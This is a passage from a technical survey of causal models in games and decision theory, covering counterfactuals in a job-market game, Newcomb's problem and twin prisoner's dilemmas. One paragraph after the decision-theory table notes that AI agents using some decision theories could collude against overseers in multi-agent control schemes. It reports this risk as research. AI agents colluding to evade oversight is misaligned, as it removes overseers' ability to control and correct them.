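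If an intervention changes the best response of one agent in a loop, the other agents in the loop may have to change their strategies too, and little of the old equilibrium may remain. The principle then does not help to choose among the new equilibria.

### What if the worker had gone to university?

We can now use the payoffs to answer the job-market question: what would the expected utility of a worker who did not go to university have been if they had gone, without the firm knowing about the change when it chose its hiring rule?

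This evidence rules out the equilibria in which everybody goes. Two families remain:

- **Nobody goes.** Staying away is no evidence about temperament, so the answer is the same as when somebody forces an average worker to go without telling the firm: 5q − 3/2, where q is the chance that the firm hires a graduate.
- **Half of the hard-working workers go.** A quarter of all workers are hard-working and stay away, and half are lazy and stay away. The worker is therefore hard-working with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. The firm hires every graduate, so the worker would have got 5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 10/3.

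Hammond and colleagues give 7/2 as the only answer in both the preprint and the published article, but this does not follow from their payoffs. In the first family, 7/2 is correct only if q = 1. In the second, we would get 7/2 by skipping the abduction step and treating the worker as an average member of the population.

A check on the second family confirms 10/3. Forcing everybody to go to university without the firm's knowledge gives workers 7/2 on average. The quarter who were going anyway are all hard-working and get 4. The other three quarters must then average 10/3, since 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 10/3 = 7/2.

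In either family, the worker would not have gained by going. In the first, they would have got at most 7/2 instead of 5. In the second, workers who stay away get 4 on average. With a degree, the hard-working ones would also have got 4 and the lazy ones 3.

In the pre-policy version, Hammond and colleagues ask what the worker's expected utility would be if the worker's rule were always to go, given that it is actually never to go. The firm now knows about the new rule, so the worker would get 7/2, as in the earlier case where the firm knew that everybody had to go. The printed answer is correct in this case.

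Both principles give this result, because the firm's best responses to the two rules differ and its own rule has to be recomputed. The firm could treat non-graduates however it liked, since there would be none.

We can also combine evidence about one worker with a change that the firm knows about. Suppose a particular worker stayed away, and we ask what they would have got if the rule had been to go regardless of temperament. The firm would hire everybody, but what we learned about this worker's temperament still applies:

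| Expected utility of a worker who stayed away | Nobody used to go | Half of hard-working workers went |
|---|---|---|
| What they actually get | 5 | 4 |
| If they had gone, firm unaware | 5q − 3/2 | 10/3 |
| If the rule had been to go, firm aware | 7/2 | 10/3 |

The worker's temperament stays the same in the counterfactual world even when the equilibrium changes, so recomputing the decision rules does not discard all the evidence.

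### Dawid's objection

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects to basing causal inference on counterfactuals at all. He argues that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise or test a model's assumptions about it, even though the conclusions may depend on them.

In an example from *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014), Y₁ and Y₀ are the logarithms of how long a headache would last with and without aspirin. Each has a normal distribution with variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. A trial can estimate both means and the variance but not ρ, because nobody can both take and not take aspirin for the same headache.

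The share of headaches that aspirin lengthens depends on ρ. Suppose, for illustration, that σ = 1 and aspirin lowers the mean of Y by 1. Then Y₁ − Y₀ has variance 2(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, aspirin shortens every headache. If ρ = 0, it lengthens about 24% of them, and if ρ = −1, about 31%. All three models fit the same trial data equally well. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin does not need to know which is right, because the expected loss from each option depends only on the distribution of Y under that option.

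Dawid does not reject every counterfactual. He distinguishes the effects of causes (will aspirin help my headache?) from the causes of effects (did my headache go because I took aspirin?). He thinks that answering questions of the second type, which arise when courts assign responsibility, probably requires counterfactual reasoning. But he expects some of the answers to remain ambiguous however much data we have.

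The noise in an agent's decision raises the same problem. The firm's chances of hiring somebody with and without a degree correspond to the two distributions of Y, and the dependence between its random draws in the two cases corresponds to ρ. Hammond and colleagues' construction makes the draws independent, but this is a convention that no observation of the firm's choices supports.

### Replies and bounds

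Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that counterfactuals are the same kind of claim as scientific laws. Ohm's law lets us calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once. Pearl also argues that a wrong assumption does no harm if the conclusion that depends on it has no practical consequences, and that if the conclusion does have consequences, we can use them to test the assumption.

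Pearl would test the aspirin question by following people through several headaches. If aspirin worked for somebody last time, the counterfactual predicts how likely they are to benefit next time. This assumes that people's characteristics stay the same between headaches, and he considers that assumption testable in principle.

The test works for lasting differences between people, but not for noise that is new on each occasion. To apply it to the firm, we could resubmit the hired graduate's application without the degree. If the firm's random number belongs to the applicant and stays fixed, the result shows how the two decisions are linked. If the firm draws a new number each time, it will hire half of these applicants whichever of the three methods it uses, so the test cannot distinguish the methods. If a program makes the decision, we could rerun the original decision with the same random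 seed, but a human recruiter has no seed to reset and may also remember the applicant.

Pearl also replies that data can refute some counterfactual assumptions. One is *monotonicity*, which for the firm means that a degree never prevents anybody from getting the job. If degrees are also assigned as if at random, the share of hired graduates who needed the degree is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 37.5%, so the other 62.5% would have got the job anyway. The first method in the table of three gives the same answer. An experiment in which degrees reduced hiring would refute monotonicity. But hiring rates of 80% and 50% are also compatible with the other two methods, so monotonicity could be false even if no such experiment refuted it.

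Pearl argues that questions that depend on the outcome are common in practice, because people usually decide after seeing something the decision could change, such as a patient's symptoms. The dispute has continued over medical treatment, where *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls the approach proposed by Pearl and others for choosing individual patients' treatments "dangerously misguided" compared with ordinary statistical decision theory.

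When the data do not determine an answer, we can report the range of answers that fit them. Suppose the firm hires a share a of applicants with a degree and a share b of the same kind of applicants without one. The chance that a hired graduate would have got the job anyway lies between

max(0, a + b − 1)/a and min(a, b)/a.

With 80% and 50%, the bounds are 37.5% and 62.5%, so the first two methods in the table are the extreme cases. If the firm hired half of each group, the bounds would be 0% and 100%, so the data would not narrow the range at all.

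Researchers also use bounds for the effects of interventions, for instance when some patients in a trial do not take their assigned treatment. Balke and Pearl derived such bounds in 1997 by assuming that each patient's behaviour is a fixed function of the treatment offered and some hidden characteristics. Dawid accepts these bounds and later derived them without that assumption. Pearl points out that the extreme cases which reach the bounds still describe patients who behave deterministically, such as those who would never take the treatment. For Pearl, this shows that deterministic models are useful even to people who doubt that they are true.

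In games, the width of the bounds depends on the question. The answer of 10/3 for the worker who stayed away from university does not depend on how the firm or the worker randomises. Calculating it requires knowing the share of each temperament among those who stay away, the firm's treatment of graduates, and the cost of university for each temperament. Data and experiments could in principle supply all three. The answer also assumes that going to university would not have changed the worker's temperament, and that no other hidden trait affects both the worker's choice and their payoff. Dawid's own framework covers such questions as the "effect of treatment on the treated".

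We could also measure q experimentally by secretly sending a few workers to university in a market where nobody goes. But we can answer the question about the hired graduate only if we know or assume how the firm's random draws are linked.

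## Whether choosing an action is an intervention

In the interventions so far, an official, a regulator or a government changed a system of agents from outside. An agent weighing its options also asks what would happen if a variable took a certain value, but that variable is its own decision. Whether the agent should treat this decision as an intervention matters when another variable depends on what kind of agent it is.

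### Acts and actions

In the chapter *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* of his book *Causality* (2000), Pearl distinguishes acts from actions. An *act* is behaviour seen from outside. It has causes, such as the agent's motives, and an observer can use it as evidence about them. An *action* is an option as seen by an agent who is still deciding and treats it as an intervention. In his lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl draws arrows from an act's causes to the act, but omits them for an action. He advises people who are deciding whether to do something to ignore the evidence that doing it would give about its causes.

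The slides also contain data that show why. Forty men and forty women had the same illness, and some of them took a drug:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everybody | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Men recover more often than women and also take the drug more often, so the drug looks helpful overall although each sex does worse with it. A doctor who picked the option with the higher observed recovery rate would withhold the drug from any patient recorded as a man or a woman, but give it to a patient whose sex wasn't recorded. If sex is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% of patients would recover if everyone were given the drug, and 50% would recover if no one were. The doctor should therefore withhold it in all three cases.

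In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Pearl adds that people who reasoned like this doctor would avoid seeing a doctor to make illness less likely, and tamper with barometers to prevent storms. He defines the expected utility of an option x as

EU(x) = ∑ P(y | do(x)) × U(y),

where the sum is over the possible outcomes y.

Conditioning on x and intervening to set x often give the same answer. Pearl showed in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) that, given the values of a variable's parents, it makes no difference whether the variable took its value naturally or through an intervention. The question therefore did not come up for the single agent in a SCIM, since that agent observes everything that influences its decision except its own random noise, which affects nothing else. Conditioning and intervening can give different answers if another variable depends on the agent's disposition.

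### Newcomb's problem as a causal graph

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right in 99% of previous cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

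MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw this problem with mechanism variables, the added variables that stand for how other variables are produced. In the lower layer, the decision D and the prediction P both have arrows to the payoff U. There is no arrow between D and P, because changing either one would leave the other as it was. In the upper layer are the agent's decision rule Π and the prediction's mechanism Θ_P. An arrow runs from Π to Θ_P because the predictor responds to the rule. This creates an open path between the decision and the prediction:

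D ← Π → Θ_P → P

Unlike a decision in an influence diagram, this decision has a probability distribution from the start, so the agent can condition on it. The agent can calculate the value of each option in three ways.

An agent that *conditions on the act* evaluates each act d by 𝔼[U | D = d]. One-boxing is evidence that the agent follows a one-boxing rule, which the predictor has probably detected. The agent therefore expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from one-boxing and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 from two-boxing.

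*Intervening on the act* means evaluating each action d by 𝔼[U | do(D = d)]. This cuts the arrow from Π to D, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. An agent that thinks the million is there with probability p expects $1,000,000p from one-boxing and $1,000 more from two-boxing. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses p = 1/2, which gives $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

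*Intervening on the decision rule* gives an expected utility of 𝔼[U | do(Π = π)]. The arrows out of Π remain, so both the decision and the prediction still depend on the rule. The agent expects $990,000 from a one-boxing rule and $11,000 from a two-boxing rule.

| | One-box | Two-box | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 | Evidential decision theory (EDT) |
| Intervene on the act (p = 1/2) | $500,000 | $501,000 | Causal decision theory (CDT) |
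| Intervene on the rule | $990,000 | $11,000 | Policy-based theories, including functional decision theory (FDT) |

Conditioning on the act gives the same numbers here as intervening on the rule Π, because Π has no parents in the graph and, when rules are deterministic, the act reveals the rule. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. MacDermott and colleagues express this as an intervention on Π. They use "cause" in a special sense, but this makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

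These theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it predicts one-boxers and two-boxers with the same accuracy a, conditioning on the act favours one-boxing when (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000, or a > 50.05%. Intervening on the act favours two-boxing by $1,000 at any accuracy, including 100%.

The best-response relation for games gives the same answer as CDT. It holds all other mechanisms fixed, including Θ_P, so two-boxing always pays $1,000 more. If the agent intervenes on the rule instead, it is like a leader who commits to a strategy before the follower moves.

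### When a decision counts as an intervention

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced. Both sides could use the same formula for expected utility but condition on different events. One side conditions on the act, and the other conditions on an event I that brings the act about. In the graph, I is an extra parent of the decision:

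I → D ← Π → Θ_P → P

D is a collider on this path, so I is independent of the prediction. An agent that thinks it is intervening will therefore two-box, while one that thinks its disposition produces its choice will one-box. The two agents disagree about how decisions come about, but they can still agree about what makes a choice rational.

The graphs can also reveal new cases in which EDT and CDT disagree. In Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, one gene makes people short and inclined to smoke, while another makes them short and prone to lung cancer. Muggsy knows he is short. He would dislike smoking but would hate to get cancer. If he doesn't smoke, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, which makes the cancer gene a more likely explanation of his height. Conditioning on the act therefore gives him a reason to smoke, although smoking doesn't prevent cancer. He has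 no such reason if he conditions on an intervention instead.

Stern also shows that the method has a problem when an agent already has evidence about what it will choose. The agent has then conditioned on the collider, so I is no longer independent of the agent's disposition. Stern proposes a different way of updating on such evidence and argues that it requires a different conception of choice.

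A more basic problem is that an agent may have no intervention available. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that the predictor might make mistakes only because it sees the causes of the agent's choice imperfectly. Those causes could still determine the choice completely, without any intervention I. A robot whose program determines all its movements still has decisions to make, so Schwarz thinks decision theory shouldn't assume that choices aren't fully determined by their causes. This objection has less force against Pearl, who calls free will an illusion and wants to explain in computational terms why it is useful.

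Even if some choices are not determined by their usual causes, the agent may not control how this happens. Schwarz imagines random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes cause one-boxing. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, but they are unrelated to what the agent wants.

The predictor's record also limits how common interventions can be. Suppose the predictor does no better than a coin toss on interventions, since they are independent of the agent's disposition. Then a 99% record means that at most 2% of past choices were interventions, even if the predictor was right about all the others. An agent with no reason to think it differs from past agents should therefore doubt that its own choice is an intervention.

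Schwarz takes another difficulty from Stern's earlier work. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under one, it has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of getting cancer. Under the other, both chances are 10%. Intervening and cancer are independent under each hypothesis, but intervening is evidence for the first. The probability of cancer given an intervention to smoke is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, up from 0.5 before conditioning. Conditioning on an intervention can reintroduce the kind of irrelevant evidence it was meant to remove. Stern avoids this by calculating the value of each option separately under each causal hypothesis, then averaging with the probabilities the agent gave the hypotheses before considering its choice. The chance of cancer is then 0.5 whatever the agent does.

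Schwarz at first thought this solution made interventions unnecessary, because "the box is full" and "the box is empty" could be two causal hypotheses. He changed his mind in *IDT again*. If the box is certain to be full under one hypothesis, its contents no longer vary with the prediction, and standard causal models do not allow arrows that make no difference. Newcomb's problem then has to be modeled as a single hypothesis, in which the agent should expect the predictor to have foreseen its choice, whichever option it takes. That makes two-boxing hard to derive from a causal model, even for someone who is sure that two-boxing is right.

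### A fixed prediction or a shared source

The main argument for two-boxing is that the prediction is already fixed. If the million is in the opaque box, two-boxing gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing gets $1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell the agent to take both boxes in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the principle behind this argument as aiming for "the good and not just signs of the good".

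Opponents reply that nearly all one-boxers leave as millionaires, while almost no two-boxers do. Defenders of CDT answer that one-boxers are richer because they were offered better boxes. A two-boxer who found the opaque box empty would have received nothing by taking only that box. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would make a binding commitment to one-box, because this would raise its expected winnings by $979,000. Without one, it takes both boxes after the prediction, because its choice can no longer affect what was predicted.

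The best argument for one-boxing is that the choice and the prediction share a source. The argument for two-boxing compares the two choices with the contents of the box held fixed. But if the agent's disposition determines both the choice and (almost always) the contents, a different choice would normally mean a different disposition and different contents. An agent who considers two-boxing with a full box is then basing the decision on a case that only 1% of two-boxers encounter. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that even causal decision theorists should one-box if their model includes how their beliefs, desires and intentions cause their actions.

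MacDermott and colleagues explain that experiments could measure the numbers that EDT and CDT use. For EDT, we would watch agents make their own choices, and one-boxers would end up $979,000 richer on average. For CDT, we would assign choices at random in a way the predictor could not foresee, and two-boxers would end up $1,000 richer. If we instead assigned decision rules at random before the prediction, agents with the one-boxing rule would do better by $979,000. All these results could be true at once, so they wouldn't settle the argument. An agent in Newcomb's problem makes its own choice, as in the first experiment, but it cannot bring about the result of the third because the prediction has already been made.

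Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask what assumptions would justify treating actions as interventions in ordinary data analysis. They start with models that map actions to probabilities of outcomes, without any further causal assumptions.

### When the agent can see the prediction

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The graph gains an arrow from P to D, because the agent now observes the result of the prediction.

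One-boxing is no longer the better choice under EDT. The agent conditions on what it sees, which blocks the path from its decision back to the money, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. The same is true under CDT. But agents who would two-box usually find the second box empty, and their expected winnings are $11,000. Agents who would one-box on seeing it full, and take the $1,000 otherwise, expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

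FDT achieves this by choosing a rule without conditioning on the observation. MacDermott and colleagues call such theories *updateless*. Choosing a rule isn't enough by itself. An agent that conditions on seeing a full box will take the box to be full under either rule, and so conclude that a two-boxing rule pays $1,000 more.

Updatelessness has an obvious drawback. An agent who can see a million dollars in one box and $1,000 in the other leaves the $1,000, although nothing it does now can empty the first box. Defenders of updatelessness reply that the agent is acting as it would have committed itself to act, and that agents who do so are much more likely to see a full box. Someone who thinks a decision should serve the agent's interests from now on will reject this reply, because the benefit comes entirely from having been such an agent earlier.

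This version also shows why the prediction should depend on the decision rule instead of the decision. Suppose the predictor tried to foresee the decision, and the agent's rule was to one-box only if the second box was empty. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it would fill the box and the agent would two-box. If it expected two-boxing, it would leave the box empty and the agent would one-box. Every prediction would be wrong, and the graph would contain a loop between D and P. Predicting only what the agent would do on seeing a full box removes the loop, so the problem makes sense for any rule.

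### Copies of the same program

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but software can be copied and other agents may be able to read it. Suppose the two players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma run the same program.

With EDT, each player takes its own choice as evidence of the other's, so it expects one year in prison for silence and two for confessing, and stays silent. With CDT, each player treats the other's choice as fixed, so both confess, as in the original game.

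Choosing a rule doesn't help a CDT agent here. In an ordinary causal graph, the shared source code is a common cause of both players' rules, so intervening on one player's rule cuts its link to the code and leaves the other rule unchanged. FDT instead uses a graph with an arrow from the agent's rule to its twin's, so intervening on the agent's rule changes the program's result everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this a *logical-causal* model.

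They classify theories by whether they condition, intervene in a physical model or intervene in a logical one, and by whether they are updateless:

| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Stay silent |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Confess |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Stay silent |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Stay silent |
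| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Confess |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Stay silent |

The final column matters for some proposals for controlling AI systems, which use several agents to police each other and rely on an equilibrium in which none of them cooperates with the others against the overseers. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents using some of these decision theories could collude instead.

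### Whether logical dependence can be a causal arrow

To give an arrow a causal meaning, we have to say what counts as intervening on the variable at its tail. This is ambiguous when the variable is a decision rule that others can read. If we change the agent's code before a predictor reads it, both the decision and the prediction change. If we change the code afterwards, only the decision changes. If we suppose that the program computes something different wherever it runs, every copy changes at once. Any of these could be called intervening on the decision rule, and each gives the rule different effects.

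When choosing, an agent can make only the late change by ordinary physical means. Updateless CDT evaluates the early change, which the agent could have made only before the prediction. FDT evaluates the change to every copy, which no physical event at the agent's location could cause. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) find Pearl's interventions unsatisfactory for such problems, partly because an intervention requires a graph in which the agent's action is a single, separate node. They accept this as a practical shortcut but doubt that it always identifies the best action.

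Unlike the arrows in an ordinary causal graph, the direction of a logical arrow depends on who draws it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would draw the arrow from its own rule to the other's. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately model the problem from one agent's point of view, and mention mutual causation as an alternative. We could restore the symmetry by drawing one node for the program's output, with an arrow to each player's decision. But it is mathematically impossible for a fixed program to give a different output for the same input, whereas a patient who didn't take a drug could have taken it.

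We can't easily determine by experiment where to draw these arrows. We could replace the code in every copy we know of and observe what changed. But if the predictor had only reasoned about the program without running it, we would have to decide whether its reasoning should change too, which is what we ran the experiment to find out. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem". Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the probabilities FDT requires, and solving this would take something like a formal theory of logical causation.

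They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It conditions on the decision rule, so it needs only observed associations between rules and outcomes. It agrees with FDT on all three problems in the table. The two seem to differ only in cases such as the smoking lesion, where a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares count this case as an advantage of FDT over ordinary EDT, but some philosophers doubt that the case is well defined.

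## Other ways to combine causal models with decision-makers

Causal games cover every equilibrium and distinguish interventions that agents know about from those they don't. Other models lack one or both of these features, but some are better suited to games of varying length, repeated decisions, or agents whose decision procedure we know.

### Game trees

A game tree, or extensive-form game, branches at each chance event or decision and ends in leaves that list everyone's payoffs. *Information sets* group the points that an agent cannot tell apart. The tree for the job-market game branches on temperament, then university, then hiring, which gives eight leaves. The firm has two information sets, one for graduates and one for non-graduates.

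Hammond and colleagues show how to convert a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) into a tree and back. To get a tree, we order the variables so that each comes after its parents, then branch on each in turn. Two points in the tree belong to the same information set if they represent the same decision and have the same values for everything the agent observes. We can make the tree smaller by averaging over chance variables that no agent observes. In the game with two warehouse robots, averaging over whether anything breaks reduces the tree from eight leaves to four and leaves the equilibria unchanged.

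Converting a tree to a graph requires knowing which points represent the same variable. The worker's choice appears twice in the job-market tree, once for each temperament, and nothing in the tree shows that both points are the decision whether to go to university. Once we have grouped the points by variable, the procedure merges each group into one variable and draws arrows to it from every variable earlier in the tree. It then deletes the arrows into each decision from variables the agent does not observe.

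Converting a graph to a tree and back can therefore add arrows. In the variant where the firm cares only about degrees, the rebuilt graph has an arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff that the original graph lacks, unless somebody notices that the payoffs are equal and deletes the arrow.

Both conversions preserve Nash equilibria and trembling hand perfect equilibria. Every subgame perfect equilibrium of the graph is also subgame perfect in the tree, but the converse can fail because the graph may have more subgames. In the same variant, the equilibrium that relies on the firm's empty threat is subgame perfect in the tree but not in the original graph.

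The graph can be exponentially smaller than the tree because it describes each variable once, while the tree repeats each variable for every possible history. Suppose 20 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. The graph needs 39 probabilities, while the tree has 1,048,576 leaves.

Trees are more natural for games whose length or order of moves varies. If a negotiator can walk out, that branch of the tree ends, while a graph still contains all the later offers and needs a value such as "not reached" for them. If whoever arrives first moves first, A's choice sometimes depends on B's and B's sometimes depends on A's, so a graph would need arrows in both directions, which would form a loop. Game theorists have also developed more refinements of equilibrium for trees than for graphs.

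We can intervene on a tree before or after the agents choose their strategies, but the new distribution can depend only on events earlier in the tree. If two firms choose without seeing each other's choice, one must still come first in the tree. If A comes first, we have to redraw the tree to represent an intervention that lets A respond to B's choice, whereas in the graph we only add an arrow.

Counterfactuals can also depend on the order of events in the tree, even when both orders give the same probabilities for every betting strategy. Suppose someone bets on tails and loses. If the coin toss comes before the bet in the tree, a bet on heads would certainly have won. If the bet comes first, an existing procedure for trees redraws the toss after the changed bet, so heads would have won with probability 1/2. Hammond and colleagues remedy this by putting all the random draws at the top of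 the tree, where they serve as exogenous variables.

### Settable systems

*Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) extends Pearl's models to optimisation, equilibrium and learning. Each variable has a *setting*, which is a value fixed from outside, and a *response*, which is the value that an agent or procedure would choose given the settings of other variables. The modeller divides the variables into groups, and the members of each group respond jointly to the settings of the variables outside it.

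Suppose the two firms that can join a shared project use only deterministic strategies. If each firm forms its own group, the model gives each firm's best response to the other. For example, A joins if we set B to join. If the firms form one group, their joint response must be an equilibrium, and a selection rule picks one if there are several. White and Chalak mention the convention of picking an equilibrium that is better for both players, which here is the one where both join. When the new customer raises A's payoff for working alone from 3 to 5, both work alone. The customer therefore has one definite effect, whereas a causal game would compare the new equilibrium with each of the old ones.

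This answer depends on having a good rule for selecting an equilibrium. White and Chalak give the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other opera. There are two equilibria, one where both go to the boxing and one where both go to the opera, and no convention favours either. In the coin-matching game without randomisation, there is no equilibrium to select, but each player's response to the other is still well defined. Pearl's definition requires exactly one solution, so it covers neither game.

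Settable systems can also describe the optimisation itself. In one of White and Chalak's examples, a program fits a line α + βx to data by least squares. If we fix the slope β, the best intercept α is the mean of y minus β times the mean of x. The slope therefore has a causal effect on the best intercept. With means of 10 for y and 2 for x, raising the slope from 1 to 3 lowers the best intercept from 8 to 4. If x never varies, infinitely many lines fit equally well, and White and Chalak choose β = 0 because it makes predictions simplest to compute.

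This approach suits a trading program whose code shows how it breaks ties. If we don't know how agents choose among equilibria, a single answer may be misleading, so it is safer to use the set of answers from a causal game.

### Causal models with loops

The variables in a structural causal model can also depend on each other in a loop. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) derives such models from systems that change over time. At equilibrium every rate of change is zero, which gives one equation per variable. An intervention replaces equations as usual, and if the system is stable before and after it, each set of equations has exactly one solution.

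Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, in quantities a and b, and the price is 120 − a − b. Firm A's profit is a(120 − a − b), so its best response is a = 60 − b/2. Firm B's is b = 60 − a/2. In equilibrium, each produces 40. If somebody fixes A's output at 60, we drop A's equation, and B's equation gives b = 30.

That answer assumes that B knows about the intervention before choosing. If B does not know, B still produces 40. A causal game covers both cases, giving 30 for the pre-policy intervention, which B knows about, and 40 for the post-policy one, which B does not. The model with loops represents B's adaptation as an arrow from A's output to B's, so it gives only 30.

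Ordinary causal models with loops use functions, which cannot represent an agent that is indifferent between several actions. With loops, d-separation can also wrongly imply that variables are independent, so researchers use a stricter test called σ-separation.

*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) adds players, payoffs, an equilibrium concept and a selection rule to a causal model with loops. An intervention can fix a variable, replace a payoff, change who is playing or change the selection rule. In each case we solve for the equilibrium again, as with a pre-policy intervention.

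### Players who do not know the causal model

Before defining their games, Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues consider a single decision-maker who does not know the causal model. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy the economist Leonard Savage's axioms of rationality acts as if maximising

∑ u(c) × ∑ P_g(c | do(a)) × P(g),

where the first sum is over consequences c, the second is over possible causal models g, and P(g) is the decision-maker's belief in each model.

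For example, suppose a shop has a 30% chance of a good month without advertising. Under one causal model advertising raises this to 60%, and under the other it has no effect. A good month is worth £100 and advertising costs £10. If the owner gives the first model probability p, advertising gains £(30p − 10) on average, so it is worthwhile if p is above 1/3.

In a *causal Nash equilibrium*, every player does this calculation with their own beliefs, and none expects to gain by changing only their own action. (The printed formula for games leaves out the sum over causal models, but the result for one decision-maker includes it.) Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues guarantee an equilibrium only under conditions such as a continuous range of actions, which a choice between two options does not meet.

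Such players may never discover the true model. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines a *steady state* as a combination of beliefs and an action in which the action is optimal given the beliefs, and the action's results never change the beliefs. The shop is in a steady state if p is below 1/3. It doesn't advertise, and both models predict the same sales without advertising, so the shop never learns from its sales which model is right.

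*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* adapts these games into *causal Bayesian games*, in which each possible causal structure is a separate MAID. In its example, a defender does not know whether a potential attacker can see the defender's capacity to retaliate. Here the uncertainty about structure affects only the payoffs, much as in an ordinary game with uncertain payoffs. The definition rules out direct paths between different agents' decisions, which excludes the job-market game, where the firm sees the worker's choice. A causal Bayesian game also needs more inputs than a causal game: several graphs, each player's beliefs about them, and each player's beliefs about the others' beliefs.

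### Repeated decisions and limited memory

In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) extend the single-agent structural causal influence model. They add limits on the available actions, such as a budget, and allow some variables to have neither a function nor a probability distribution. Another model can supply the values of these open variables, so models can be joined.

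Suppose a consumer decides how much to spend this year and next. The first year's model produces savings, and the second year's model has savings as an open variable. We can solve the second year for each possible level of savings, then use the results to solve the first. With 1,000 policies for each year and ten levels of savings, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

The shortcut is sure to work if the linking variables are d-separated from the second year's utility, given the second year's decisions and what the consumer observes when making them, but it can also work without this condition. Savings may not be enough as the only linking variable. For example, if high spending in one year makes people enjoy the same spending less the next year, the linking variables must also include first-year spending.

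A *structural causal decision process* repeats one such model by feeding its final values back into its open variables. It also includes a discount variable, which represents how much the agent values the future and can change over time.

In Benthall and Lujan's models, an agent remembers only what the model carries forward. They describe a consumer who sees their total resources but not how much of their income is permanent. The consumer may have no memory, one bit of memory, or a memory whose accuracy they choose and pay for. The last case could represent a firm that pays to store data. By contrast, the standard model of repeated decisions with incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process, is usually solved by assuming that the agent combines all past observations into one up-to-date belief.

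So far these processes cover only one agent. Extending them to several will be harder because a game can lack an equilibrium in behavioural policies when agents forget. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* reports no causal model with temporal dynamics that has been adapted to games, though White and Chalak had already applied settable systems to groups of agents who learn as they interact.

### Estimating effects from equilibrium data

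A simpler approach is to fit a causal model to records of what agents did, treating their actions as ordinary variables and leaving out payoffs. This can fail, as it does for the two producers if independent, normally distributed shocks of equal variance affect their reaction rules. Regressing B's output on A's then gives a slope of −0.8, although B responds to A with a slope of −0.5. The regression mixes the two firms' reactions because a shock to B's output also changes A's.

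More data would not solve this problem. A model in which only B reacts, with a slope of −0.8, gives exactly the same distribution of outputs, but it predicts different effects:

| | Both firms react (true model) | Only B reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in B's output if A produces 10 more | −5 | −8 |
| Change in A's output if B produces 10 more | −5 | 0 |

Dadgostari and Nazemi prove a general version of this result. If the shocks are normally distributed and nobody intervenes, a family of models with loops generally fits the same variances and covariances, but the models imply different causal effects. Non-normal shocks can remove this ambiguity.

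Knowing something about payoffs can also narrow the possible models. If we know that the two firms' reaction rules have the same slope, only −1/2 and −2 fit the data. We can rule out −2 because it would make successive reactions grow instead of settling down. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that a similar restriction narrows the possibilities in *potential games*, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own action, though the restriction identifies a unique model only in special cases.

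An observed change that directly affects only one firm can also identify the other's reaction. If A's unit cost rises from 0 to 6, A's output falls from 40 to 36 and B's rises from 40 to 42. Dividing B's change by A's gives −1/2, the correct slope of B's reaction to A's output.

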